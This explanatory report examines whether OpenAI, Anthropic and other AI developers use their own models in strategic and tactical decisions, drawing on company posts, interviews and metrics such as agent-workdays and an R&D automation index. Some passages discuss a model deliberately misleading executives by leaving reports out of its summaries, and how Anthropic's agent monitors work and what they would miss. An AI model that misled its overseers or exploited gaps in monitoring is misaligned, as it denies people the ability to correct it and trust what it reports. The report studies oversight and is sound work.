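# Do leading AI developers use their own AI systems for strategic and tactical decisions, and how could outsiders tell?

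## What it means for an AI company to use AI in a decision

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI developers use their own models in their work, often before anyone else can. OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Programming is the best-known use. It is much less clear whether the models also help run the companies.

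Suppose a company finished training a model in spring, will not sell it before autumn, and has not shown it to rivals. In the meantime, management has to decide what to build next, such as a larger model, a cheaper one, or perhaps a product for banks. Does anyone ask the new model what to build? If so, does its answer affect the decision, or does the company do what it would have done anyway?

### Internal deployment and unreleased models

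Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". By that definition, a version of Claude that any customer can also buy is not internally deployed, even when an Anthropic employee consults it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same wording but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes tools still under construction. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, compares several definitions and notes that the researcher Steven Adler applies the term more broadly, to a company's internal use of AI in general.

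In this report, *internal deployment* means the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can use the same system. This wider sense is more useful for a question about decisions because a chief executive can also take advice from a public chatbot. An *unreleased model* is one that the developer's staff can use but the public cannot, even if it is released later.

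When an AI company uses an unreleased model internally, it usually plans to release that model later. Pistillo points to the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the document on testing and safety that a company publishes with a model), in which Anthropic describes giving its staff several snapshots of the model during late-stage training, with more of them using it over time. Until recently, the possibility that a company would never release such a model was mostly hypothetical. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

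Stix and colleagues count the prompts and databases around a model as part of an AI system, so a company can restrict a tool to its own staff even if the tool runs on a publicly available model. Introducing its series *Building OpenAI with OpenAI*, OpenAI describes tools that it says only its staff use, but presents them as examples of what can be done with its technology and its APIs, the interfaces through which outside software reaches a model. A company's exclusive use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool runs on an unreleased model.

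Access within the company can also vary. Stix and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which the system is available to the whole company, only to chosen teams, or only to the leadership, which could mean the chief executive alone. These arrangements are hypothetical because the companies publish so little about who has access. Leadership-only access would matter most for big decisions, and it would leave the fewest people able to report that the system had been used.

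### Strategic and tactical decisions

A *strategic decision* is a choice of goals or major commitments, such as which lines of research to fund at an AI company, how much computing power to buy, or whether to release a model. A *tactical decision* is a choice of how to reach a goal already set, such as which experiment to run next or how to respond to a rival's price cut.

AI companies have been handing parts of their research to agents. Because an experiment counts as a tactical decision, this can mean handing over tactical decisions too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or company databases. For example, an agent asked why a training run has slowed down might read the logs, write and run a test, and try something else if the test doesn't explain the slowdown.

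In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Gear Live (2026) quotes the company's definition, a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. Research that long almost always involves choosing what to try next, so a system that meets the definition probably makes tactical decisions, most of them small. Anthropic uses a comparable measure. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, it counts Claude as "leading" a piece of work when the model takes a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result and a person mainly reviews and approves. Automated research is therefore already relevant to the question of tactical decisions, but neither definition includes a role for the model in deciding which research the company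 pays for.

Small choices can together shape a strategic decision, however. Suppose management funds whichever approach shows the best early results, and agents have chosen which early experiments to run. Humans still make the strategic decision about what to fund, but the agents have determined the options. Kwon and Casper list both strategic planning and experiment design among the jobs that companies have reason to automate. They argue that expertise in either is scarce, and that a company that can multiply it gains on its rivals. This incentive is a reason to expect such use, but their argument includes no example of a board that planned this way.

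### Four levels of use

"Using AI in a decision" can mean anything from looking up a number to letting a machine sign the order. The scale that follows is this reference's own device, not an industry standard, and it sorts cases by how much of the decision the AI system does:

- **Retrieval:** the system finds and summarises information for a person who decides.
- **Analysis:** the system forecasts, compares or criticises options that people have framed.
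- **Recommendation:** the system proposes a course of action, and a person accepts or rejects it.
- **Delegated decision:** the system decides and acts within set limits, and people review the result afterwards or not at all.

Stix and colleagues use a scale with three steps: light professional usage, work support, and the AI system as a virtual worker. The scale measures how much work a person hands over, which can differ from how much the AI influences decisions. For example, an agent could spend a week rewriting code for a new chip without making any decision that matters to the board, while a chief executive who asks one question would be at "light professional usage" even if the answer settled an acquisition.

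One decision can illustrate all four levels. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 December, a rival has just launched a strong one, and management wonders whether to bring the date forward to 1 November. Companies do face such choices. TechCentral's *Anthropic weighs new model launch to blunt OpenAI's Astra surge* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. The details below are invented.

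At the retrieval level, the head of product asks the AI system for everything in the company's files relevant to the date. The system returns two pages covering the rival's prices, the state of the safety tests, the server capacity free in November, and the customers who have complained about waiting, leaving people to do the rest of the work on the decision.

When the executives use the system for analysis, they give it their two dates and ask it to compare them. It forecasts $40 million in lost sales from waiting, estimates a one-in-five chance that a shorter test period misses a serious fault, and objects that the November plan assumes a data centre will open on time. It does not recommend a date. Companies may already do something similar without asking about dates. According to the essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, they use unreleased models to analyse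 the results of safety tests. Those results are an obvious input to a decision on release.

The executives move to recommendation when they ask the system what they should do. It might propose dates nobody had thought of, such as 15 November for business customers only and December for everyone else, once the tests are complete. The executives can still refuse, but they are now considering the system's option, and people who would never have come up with it may find it hard to explain why they should reject it.

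If the decision were delegated, management would let an agent move the release date by up to five weeks in either direction, provided that the model had passed every required test and enough servers were free. The agent would watch the market, pick the day, reserve the servers and notify the sales staff, and someone would read the log the following week. This is hypothetical for the release of a major model, but letting an agent choose the order in which a batch of experiments runs is much closer to what the definitions of automated research describe.

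The example also shows that there is no sharp line between strategy and tactics. If the company has already decided to release the model, releasing it a month earlier or later is a tactical decision. But if an earlier release means shortening safety testing by a month, the executives are in effect reconsidering whether the model is fit for release, which is a strategic decision.

### Why retrieval can steer a decision

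The four levels don't necessarily run from least to most influence. Even retrieval can shape a decision, because a person who relies on an AI's summary is choosing from what the summary includes.

In the release-date example, the company might have sixty documents on the model's tests, three of which describe a fault that appears only in very long sessions. The system's two-page summary can cover perhaps ten of them. If it mentions the fault, the executives weigh a month of revenue against a known defect and stay with December. If it leaves the fault out, they believe the risk is negligible and choose November. The same people, using the same judgement, reach a different decision because of what the summary includes, even though the system gives no advice.

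A search tool could bury the three reports without anyone intending it, simply by favouring recent documents or those that many colleagues have opened. A model that set out to mislead the leadership, a danger that Stix and colleagues mention, could also bury them at this stage. The executives would struggle to notice, because they cannot see what was left out. A recommendation is easier to resist in this respect, because everybody can see that it is a recommendation and ask for the reasons. A human chief of staff who picks which memos reach the boss poses much the same problem. The boss can ask the chief of staff what else came in, or query a good search tool again, but only if someone thinks to do so.

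A single instruction can bias what an AI tool retrieves, as one public product has shown. Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a time had a standing instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, according to press reports that Stix and colleagues cite and that an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every user's request and that users normally do not see. Kwon and Casper note that staff inside an AI company may be able to edit that text themselves. An employee who wanted the November date could instruct the tool to leave out draft test reports, and might even consider this harmless tidying.

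### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that an AI company "uses its AI to make decisions" can mean three things: that people there *use* a model, that the model's advice *changes* what they decide, or that the model is *unreleased*. Each can be true without the others. The second is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing the decision with what people would have decided without the advice. If executives are leaning towards a November date and choose it after the model recommends it, they have used the model, but its advice may have changed nothing.

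A post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, is easy to mistake for evidence of all three claims because it describes heavy use of an unreleased model and a change of plan. In the post, dated 5 September 2026 and quoted in the newsletter piece *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Sottiaux wrote that Astra had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months and would ship the results at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in the middle of the following year. By his account, the dates moved because his colleagues could build faster, and two hundred extra engineers might have had the same effect. He does not say that anyone asked Astra what to ship or when.

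Figures on volume can be misread in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the company's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is strong evidence of use, but it doesn't show who chose the work, since the agents could have spent those days looking things up or choosing one experiment after another. Scripps News reports, under a headline about AI "building its own successor", that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development. "Leads" has the limited sense given above, that Claude finishes tasks from a prompt and a human reviews the work at the end. The figure doesn't show that Claude chooses what the next Claude will be, though a reader could come away thinking so.

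Statements from company leaders are more directly relevant but vaguer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a podcast interviewer that in his new workflow "I think with AI and work with my colleagues", which Stix and colleagues cite as a sign that the use of AI for knowledge work reaches the highest levels. The quote is good evidence of that, but Nadella named no model and no decision that AI had changed. OpenAI goes further in a series on its own tools, which describes "systems that shape daily decisions". "Shape" could describe any of the four levels, including retrieval, and "daily" suggests tactics more than strategy. The series opens under the name of the company's chief commercial officer, whose job is to sell such systems to other businesses, so it seems fair to discount its claims somewhat.

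Having a powerful unreleased model does not show that a company's leaders consult it. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far stronger than their public ones, and that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of a research version of Claude that the public does not have. This establishes that staff used an unreleased model, but not that the model is any good at choosing a release date or that Anthropic's executives have ever asked it to choose one.

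## OpenAI: office agents, automated research and plans brought forward

OpenAI's staff have described their use of AI in a series on office tools, essays by the finance chief, a statistical post about research, and interviews. Nearly all of these people have AI to sell, which gives more reason to doubt their claims about how much the tools help than their descriptions of what the tools do.

### Office tools

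In September 2025 OpenAI began the series on its own tools with five examples. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported how OpenAI employees outside engineering use Codex, the company's coding agent, and NDTV repeated the Journal's examples. The table sorts both sets by level of use. The labels in the last column are not OpenAI's.

| Tool | What it does | Level of use |
|---|---|---|
| GTM Assistant | Gathers what the company knows about a customer before a sales meeting | Retrieval |
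| DocuGPT | Turns contracts into searchable data for the finance team | Retrieval |
| Research Assistant | Finds trends in millions of customer-support tickets | Retrieval, some analysis |
| Codex, daily dashboard | Collects customer details and usage numbers, and summarises emails and Slack messages | Retrieval |
| Codex, billing complaints | Checks the records and finds the fault, which an employee then confirms | Recommendation |
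| Codex, legal checks | Reviews what new employees disclose, drafts replies, flags ties to competitors | Recommendation |
| Inbound Sales Assistant | Answers potential customers and passes the qualified ones to sales staff | Delegated decision |
| Support Agent | Handles support requests while staff improve the system | Probably delegated decision |

The tools with the most freedom make the least important decisions. If the Inbound Sales Assistant misjudges a potential customer, OpenAI loses a sale. None of the eight uses involves deciding what OpenAI builds or how much it spends.

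The billing example shows how a check by another team can disappear. An employee with a complaint about a bill used to ask the billing or operations team to look into it. Now Codex investigates, and the employee reviews the answer. Ashton Summers, an account director, told the Journal that this removes "reliance on other teams". The person approving the answer presumably often knows less about billing than the colleague who used to supply it.

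Research Assistant, which reports trends in customer feedback and has nothing to do with AI research, probably has the widest influence. If product managers use those trends to decide what to fix, the way it groups complaints affects the product plan. Two hundred differently worded complaints about the same fault might appear as one large problem or a dozen small ones. OpenAI says its teams now act on customer feedback in minutes instead of weeks, but doesn't name a product decision that resulted.

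### The finance department

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has said more than her colleagues about how the company's management uses AI. In an April 2026 interview with the Associated Press, she gave the modest example of using ChatGPT to summarise her emails and Slack messages.

By August her department was demonstrating more ambitious uses. *What OpenAI's finance team is becoming in the age of AI* (Estrada, 2026) describes a webinar in which three members of the strategic finance team demonstrated ChatGPT Work, an agent that operates across a company's apps and files. One had it compare the board slides with the actual figures and catch the discrepancies. The presenters also said that Friar values a "CFO spotlight", which identifies the month's top priorities and the biggest gaps between planned and actual figures.

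Ranking variances by size is arithmetic, but picking the month's top priorities takes some judgement about what matters, so the list can influence what Friar pays attention to even though it makes no recommendations. The check on the board slides is also close to strategic decisions because directors rely on those numbers, though correcting a number is very different from advising the board what to do about it.

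Friar (2026), in *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, gives the best evidence of AI-assisted analysis at OpenAI. Her team is building a forecast that updates continuously. It starts from a statistical baseline and adds evidence from sales conversations and customer accounts. If the baseline is missing a new customer commitment, the system presents the evidence and shows how including the commitment would change the forecast for the quarter or the year. Finance staff then inspect the assumptions, compare scenarios and decide whether to change the approved forecast. Friar says the team is still working towards full automation.

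Her marketing example comes closer to a recommendation. A dashboard plots the return on advertising as spending rises. The curve normally flattens because the easiest customers to win come first. Suppose the last $100,000 of advertising brought in $110,000 of sales in one country and $180,000 in another. The chart would show that the next dollar should go to the second country. Friar writes in the caption that the curves "highlight where investment should be rebalanced". Shifting an advertising budget is a tactical decision, but she presents the tool as help with capital allocation. The same method could in principle guide much larger commitments.

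It is hard to tell how much of this work the AI itself does. One of Friar's employees, who had never written code, used Codex to build a tool that splits the monthly advertising forecast into weekly and daily plans. The tool adjusts for weekdays and holidays and ties every number to the approved model, but it may do no more than a good spreadsheet could. A marketing manager who moves money because of the tool's chart is relying on software that an AI wrote rather than taking an AI's advice.

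Friar insists that people are responsible for the results. She says that finance staff validate the numbers and sign off the monthly accounts, and that they should have to authorise every change to an approved baseline. She also wrote on LinkedIn that AI does not replace human judgement and that OpenAI should "lead by example" as it helps other companies adopt AI (Fortune, 2026). One of the webinar's presenters called the system "governed and auditable", but Estrada noted that there was little discussion of how anyone audits agents' decisions.

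The finance department clearly uses AI for analysis, but it is less clear whether the analysis changes decisions. Friar tells other finance chiefs to ask whether AI helped them "make a better decision", but she doesn't describe a decision of her own that AI changed. Her account also doesn't show that the department uses an unreleased model, because ChatGPT Work is a product that OpenAI sells.

### How OpenAI measured its automated research

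OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, gives the company's most detailed figures on AI in its research. The best-known is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. To calculate this, OpenAI converted the total running time of agents across its research organisation in mid-August into standard eight-hour days and compared it with the human total. Before June, the agents' total was still smaller than the human total.

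OpenAI's figure counts an agent left running for 24 hours as three workdays, whether it solves a problem or makes no progress. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI did not measure output. The company warns that research has many bottlenecks and that its overall pace probably won't keep up with such numbers. The figure also covers all agents together, so it doesn't show how much of the work unreleased models did.

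OpenAI measured how heavily individual researchers use agents, valuing their use at the API prices an outside customer would pay. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The gap suggests that a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the total. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these figures. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

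Researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The agents could be the cause, but OpenAI points out that it also had far more computing power than before, which would allow more experiments even if people still set up every one by hand.

#### Who makes the small decisions

The figures on how often humans intervened are the most useful for judging tactical decisions. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

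OpenAI fairly presents this as a sign that agents still need a good deal of steering. But it also means that in somewhat under half of the successful tasks, the agent got from the request to a working result without anyone stepping in. These tasks would have taken a person half a day or a full day, and the agent chose what to try, what to drop and when to stop. Those are delegated tactical decisions, and this is the clearest public evidence that OpenAI's agents make them.

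The result has two limitations. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the tasks that require the most judgement, because a classifier can seldom check the answer to a vague research question. Counting interventions also gives correcting a file name the same weight as telling the agent that its whole approach is wrong.

The agents' technical advice also seems to be replacing advice from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. By OpenAI's account, attendance has fallen in 2026 and one team has stopped holding the sessions, though Kahn reports that several teams have stopped. Posts in one of the main internal help channels have fallen too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. This is indirect evidence that advice from AI affects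 what people do, since researchers who stop asking colleagues how to fix an experiment are presumably acting on what the agent tells them.

#### Who sets the research priorities

OpenAI also tried to measure what kind of work researchers give to agents. It used a classification from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Decide" is the closest to strategic decisions, since it covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. OpenAI sorted the tokens (short chunks of text) that its coding agents produced and found that high-level planning made up a "minimal fraction".

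This is some evidence against the idea that agents already plan OpenAI's research, but it is weaker than it looks, because tokens measure the amount of text and advice is short. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company's page for business customers, gives a starting price of $50 per million output tokens for its newest model. At that price, $600 buys 12 million tokens. A page of advice on which of three research projects to cancel might take a thousand. If a research manager asked for such a page every morning and followed it exactly, planning would still be less than 0.01 per cent of a typical researcher's use.

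The count covers coding agents in the research organisation, so it could also miss the people who matter most for strategic decisions. For example, it would probably not include an executive's conversation with ChatGPT, in an ordinary chat window, about how to divide next year's budget.

OpenAI also states that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. Friar (2026) repeated the first two points two days later in *The Work Now Within Reach*. OpenAI offers no measurements to support the statement and has an interest in being believed, since the post containing it also argues that AI research must stay under human control. But the statement is specific, and it is consistent with a system that needs help with most half-day tasks. If true, it rules out delegated strategic decisions but not the other three levels,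 because a research director who reads an agent's comparison of five projects and then picks one has still set the priority.

The word "still" also matters, because OpenAI says researchers are handing over higher-level and longer tasks more often, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI builds such a system, the company would have to drop or reword at least part of the statement.

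### Plans moved forward by six months

In a post on 5 September, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, credited the unreleased Astra with moving some of OpenAI's plans forward by six months. He could mean that Astra made earlier dates feasible, or that it also helped to choose the new plan.

Sottiaux's wording fits the first reading, since he credits faster work and the plans already had dates. Suppose a product needs 2,600 days of engineering. A team that completes ten of them each working day will finish in about a year. If a new model doubles that pace, the team will finish in about six months, and the manager can work out the new date without asking the model for advice.

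The second reading would require Astra to have done something else, such as comparing the plans or proposing which to bring forward. This is possible, since Sottiaux wrote that "some" plans moved, so somebody chose which ones, and a person with access to a powerful model might well have asked it. Nothing in the post suggests this, but the post is only two sentences long, so the omission isn't strong evidence against it. The post supports a claim about what had become feasible and leaves open how OpenAI chose which plans to move.

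Even the first reading depends on one person's estimate. OpenAI's page for business customers says that it rolled Astra out internally "weeks before launch". If most employees had used it only for weeks, the six-month figure must be partly a forecast of how quickly they would work, since they could not yet have saved that much time. Sottiaux also leads a product that runs on Astra, and he was writing just after its launch.

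The examples on that page are about production and engineering. Developer and marketing staff used Astra and Codex to edit three hours of footage from several cameras into a promotional video. Engineers used Astra to diagnose and fix slow Codex sessions in a test environment. The cause was the allocator, the part of a program that hands out memory. Switching to a different one cut the delay per turn to one twenty-fifth but raised peak memory use by about 30%. Accepting higher memory use in exchange for a shorter delay is a small tactical decision, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the engineers or the model made it.

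Liberty, whose newsletter reproduced Sottiaux's post, wonders whether unreleased models might also help with capital-spending plans. At OpenAI that would be a strategic use, but Liberty gives no evidence that it happens.

### Altman's "AI CEO"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about handing his job to an AI. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), an interview recorded that October, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would be ashamed if another big company was "run by an AI CEO" before OpenAI was. When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, perhaps the finance department, Altman said he meant the whole company, eventually.

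He went on to call this a thought experiment. He asks himself what would have to happen before an AI could run OpenAI much better than he does, and uses the answer to think about how to organise the company. He was describing an aim, and when asked when AIs might do 85% of the work of running one sizeable division, he guessed a small single-digit number of years.

In July 2026 Altman seemed to reverse himself. He told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the world wants to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and that people "don't really want an AI CEO", according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, which draws on a Business Insider report.

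Altman's position changed less than the headline suggests. In the earlier interview he had already said that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even when that is irrational, and that society might take much longer to accept an AI chief executive than the technology would take to arrive. He does seem to have become less confident in the models. In 2025 he thought an AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at most of the actual decision-making, but in 2026 he spoke of a kind of judgement that people are very good at and AIs "deeply struggle with".

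Neither statement shows who or what advises him now. The second is about responsibility, and a human chief executive who accepted all of a model's recommendations would still be the responsible person the public wants.

Cowen did ask about present practice. OpenAI was in talks with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and he asked whether its management learns what it needs to know about such countries by reading 25 books, asking GPT-6 or bringing in three experts. "We bring in experts," Altman said, adding that they also talk to the US government a lot. When Cowen pointed out he could just ask his own model, Altman said he didn't expect GPT-6 to have that sort of intangible knowledge, though OpenAI had a test for something close to it.

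In this first-hand account of how OpenAI prepares for a strategic decision, the advisers are people. But the account is a year old, predates Astra, and does not show that Altman keeps AI away from his work. When asked how he uses Pulse, a ChatGPT feature, he said he talks to ChatGPT about two things, family and work. Talking about work could mean anything from tidying an email to weighing an acquisition. In the same interview, he said OpenAI was "very far" from having an internal system in which people's agents settle most office matters with each other, mainly because nobody there had tried to build one.

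Some managers at OpenAI already seem to run teams of AI agents. In *The future of the firm*, an essay that gives their own views and not the company's, Asirvatham and Mokski write that they began managing teams at OpenAI at twenty-four, which is "less impressive once you meet our teams". They appear to be joking that the teams are largely AI. Humans give the orders in this arrangement, so it is close to the opposite of having an AI chief executive.

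In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman said that Astra was already transforming how people work at OpenAI, and that human judgement and oversight must be kept forever. He also explained a major strategic decision, saying that OpenAI cancelled the video app Sora because it was short of computing power and had to concentrate on fewer things. Friar had told the Associated Press much the same in April, saying that the company needed enough computing power for its next model.

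Brockman said that colleagues with diverse opinions argue over OpenAI's strategy and rethink things from first principles. Neither he nor Friar credited a model with any part in the Sora decision. But executives seldom mention the consultants or deputies whose memos they have read, so they might not mention a model either.

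## Anthropic: research led by Claude, and what the company told investors

Most of what Anthropic has published about its own use of Claude concerns engineers and researchers, not executives. In August 2025 it asked some of them which tasks they give Claude and which they keep. A year later it was measuring how much of its research Claude leads, and in October 2026 it told investors how that research fits into its business plan.

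### What the staff keep for themselves

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. It also used software to classify 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, its coding agent, in February and August 2025.

The share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9% in those six months. This is the study's closest measure of advice on decisions, but the decisions are about software. For example, an engineer might ask whether to split a slow program in two or rewrite it. The answer is tactical advice that could save or waste a week, but it doesn't affect which products Anthropic sells.

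A growing share doesn't measure how much advice people asked for, either, because Anthropic's sampling shows only how staff divided their use among tasks. If staff ran 10,000 sessions in February and 10,000 in August, the number involving planning rose from 100 to 990. If they ran 50,000 in August, it rose to 4,950. Anthropic adds that teams may have changed which jobs they use Claude Code for. Engineers who moved their planning from an ordinary chat window to the coding agent would raise the share without asking for any more advice.

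In the interviews, people consistently said they didn't use Claude for high-level or strategic thinking, or for design decisions that depend on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. These answers are compatible with the growth in planning if engineers were discussing plans with Claude and then deciding for themselves, in which case Claude's role would be analysis or recommendation. Many called the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep a "moving target" that they renegotiate as the models improve.

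Some Anthropic engineers clearly do act on Claude's advice. One compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which the engineer first used only for unfamiliar routes but now follows even on the daily commute, trusting its detours. Another asks Claude to "be the expert" on unfamiliar subjects and suggest what to consider. But a security engineer described a clever proposal from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would notice. People who rely on Claude for the subjects they know least about would struggle to catch such a proposal. Other engineers avoid the problem by using Claude only for work they fully understand.

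Claude also affects what people work on without advising them. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with its help would not have happened otherwise, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies at once to try different approaches to the same problem. Researchers who work this way can compare results instead of guessing in advance which approach is best.

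Anthropic received 68 survey responses from posts in Slack channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people on selected teams, and it interviewed the first 53 people who responded. The answers were not anonymous. Anthropic accepts that keen users may have been more likely to reply, and that employees may have exaggerated how much Claude helps. An employee trying to make Claude look good would have little reason to deny using it for strategy, so those denials are more believable. But people like to think that they do the important thinking themselves. Because Anthropic surveyed engineers and researchers, we can learn little from the answers about the few people who set the company's strategy.

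The study is also more than a year old. The best models at the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, were publicly available, so the study is weak evidence of how staff use an unreleased model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, has newer evidence on tactical choices. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic compared models with people at picking the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was judged better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If those judgements are right, researchers have good reason to ask the model for advice, but the comparison doesn't show how often they follow it.

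Anthropic still judged people to be better than AI at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on a path where AI multiplies what a small firm can do while humans keep control of the direction.

### How the R&D Automation Index works

The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026, along with figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

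Anthropic builds the index from records of its staff's work, including Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own models then rate research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, the organisation whose list of research phases OpenAI used. The scale's automation levels run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic then reports how much of the work has reached each level.

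The table takes its description of AL5 from Mint, and its definitions and shares for the lower levels from Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The first two shares are calculated from the published ones by subtraction.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to less than "collaborates" | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 64% |
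| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, then builds, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved | None |

In February the share at AL4 was less than 1%. Many tasks may have been just below the boundary then, so the share could have jumped this much without Claude becoming 26 times as capable. If a researcher gave Claude five instructions during a certain kind of task in February and one in August, that work could move from AL3 to AL4 even though Claude did most of it in both months.

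Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The records could also mislead the rater, whether it is a model or a person. Someone who posts on Slack that Claude fixed a training bug may not mention that they spent the morning ruling out Claude's first three ideas. Records could also understate Claude's role, since people sometimes present work as their own when an AI did most of it.

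### Which decisions "leads" covers

Suppose a researcher tells Claude that a model gives worse answers in long conversations and asks it to find and fix the cause. Claude might look first at the training data, or at how the model handles earlier messages. It picks the test conversations, decides how many runs are enough, drops an explanation that the tests don't support, and proposes a fix. The researcher reads the result and approves it.

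This would count as AL4, because Claude made a series of tactical decisions and the researcher reviewed them together at the end, if at all. But the researcher chose the problem, and someone else had presumably decided that long conversations were worth spending money on. For the work to reach AL5, Claude would have to notice the fault itself, decide it was worth fixing, and put the fix into use with no human involved.

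Anthropic says that Claude has not reached AL5 in any area it measured. Like OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, this rules out the company fully delegating decisions to its AI, but not the AI recommending what to do. If Claude proposed ten research problems every week and the head of research always picked the first, the work would not be AL5, because a human would still be involved.

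The index also covers only AI research and development. If Amodei asked Claude whether to cut prices or delay a product launch, and followed its advice, the 26% would not change.

### How much of the agents' work people see

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. That is between five and six agents per employee, including those who do no research.

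An automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Most of these decisions must be tiny, such as opening a file or running a command.

A second system reviews what the agents have already done. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases go to humans. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so humans receive about one transcript in every one or two million from this system.

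Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch threats and harmful patterns that develop gradually across several agents. It would probably not flag an agent that spent a week on a badly chosen experiment, because a poor choice isn't dangerous. The researchers who set the tasks therefore have to do most of the checking of the agents' tactical decisions. They see the result, but they may never learn about a promising experiment that the agent decided not to run.

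Anthropic also published one result of a strategic decision. In a week of July 2026, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. Of the computing power used for research and development done by AI, about 12% went to safety. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since safety research can take many hours of human work and little computing. How a company divides its computing power is a major commitment, but outsiders can't tell from these percentages whether executives set them alone or with Claude's advice.

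### Has AI made the research faster?

A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research might be progressing much faster, or it might be producing more work of little value. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this question inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Globaia reports that METR used internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff.

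METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence of AI's effect on the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, so even this estimate is slightly short of a doubling.

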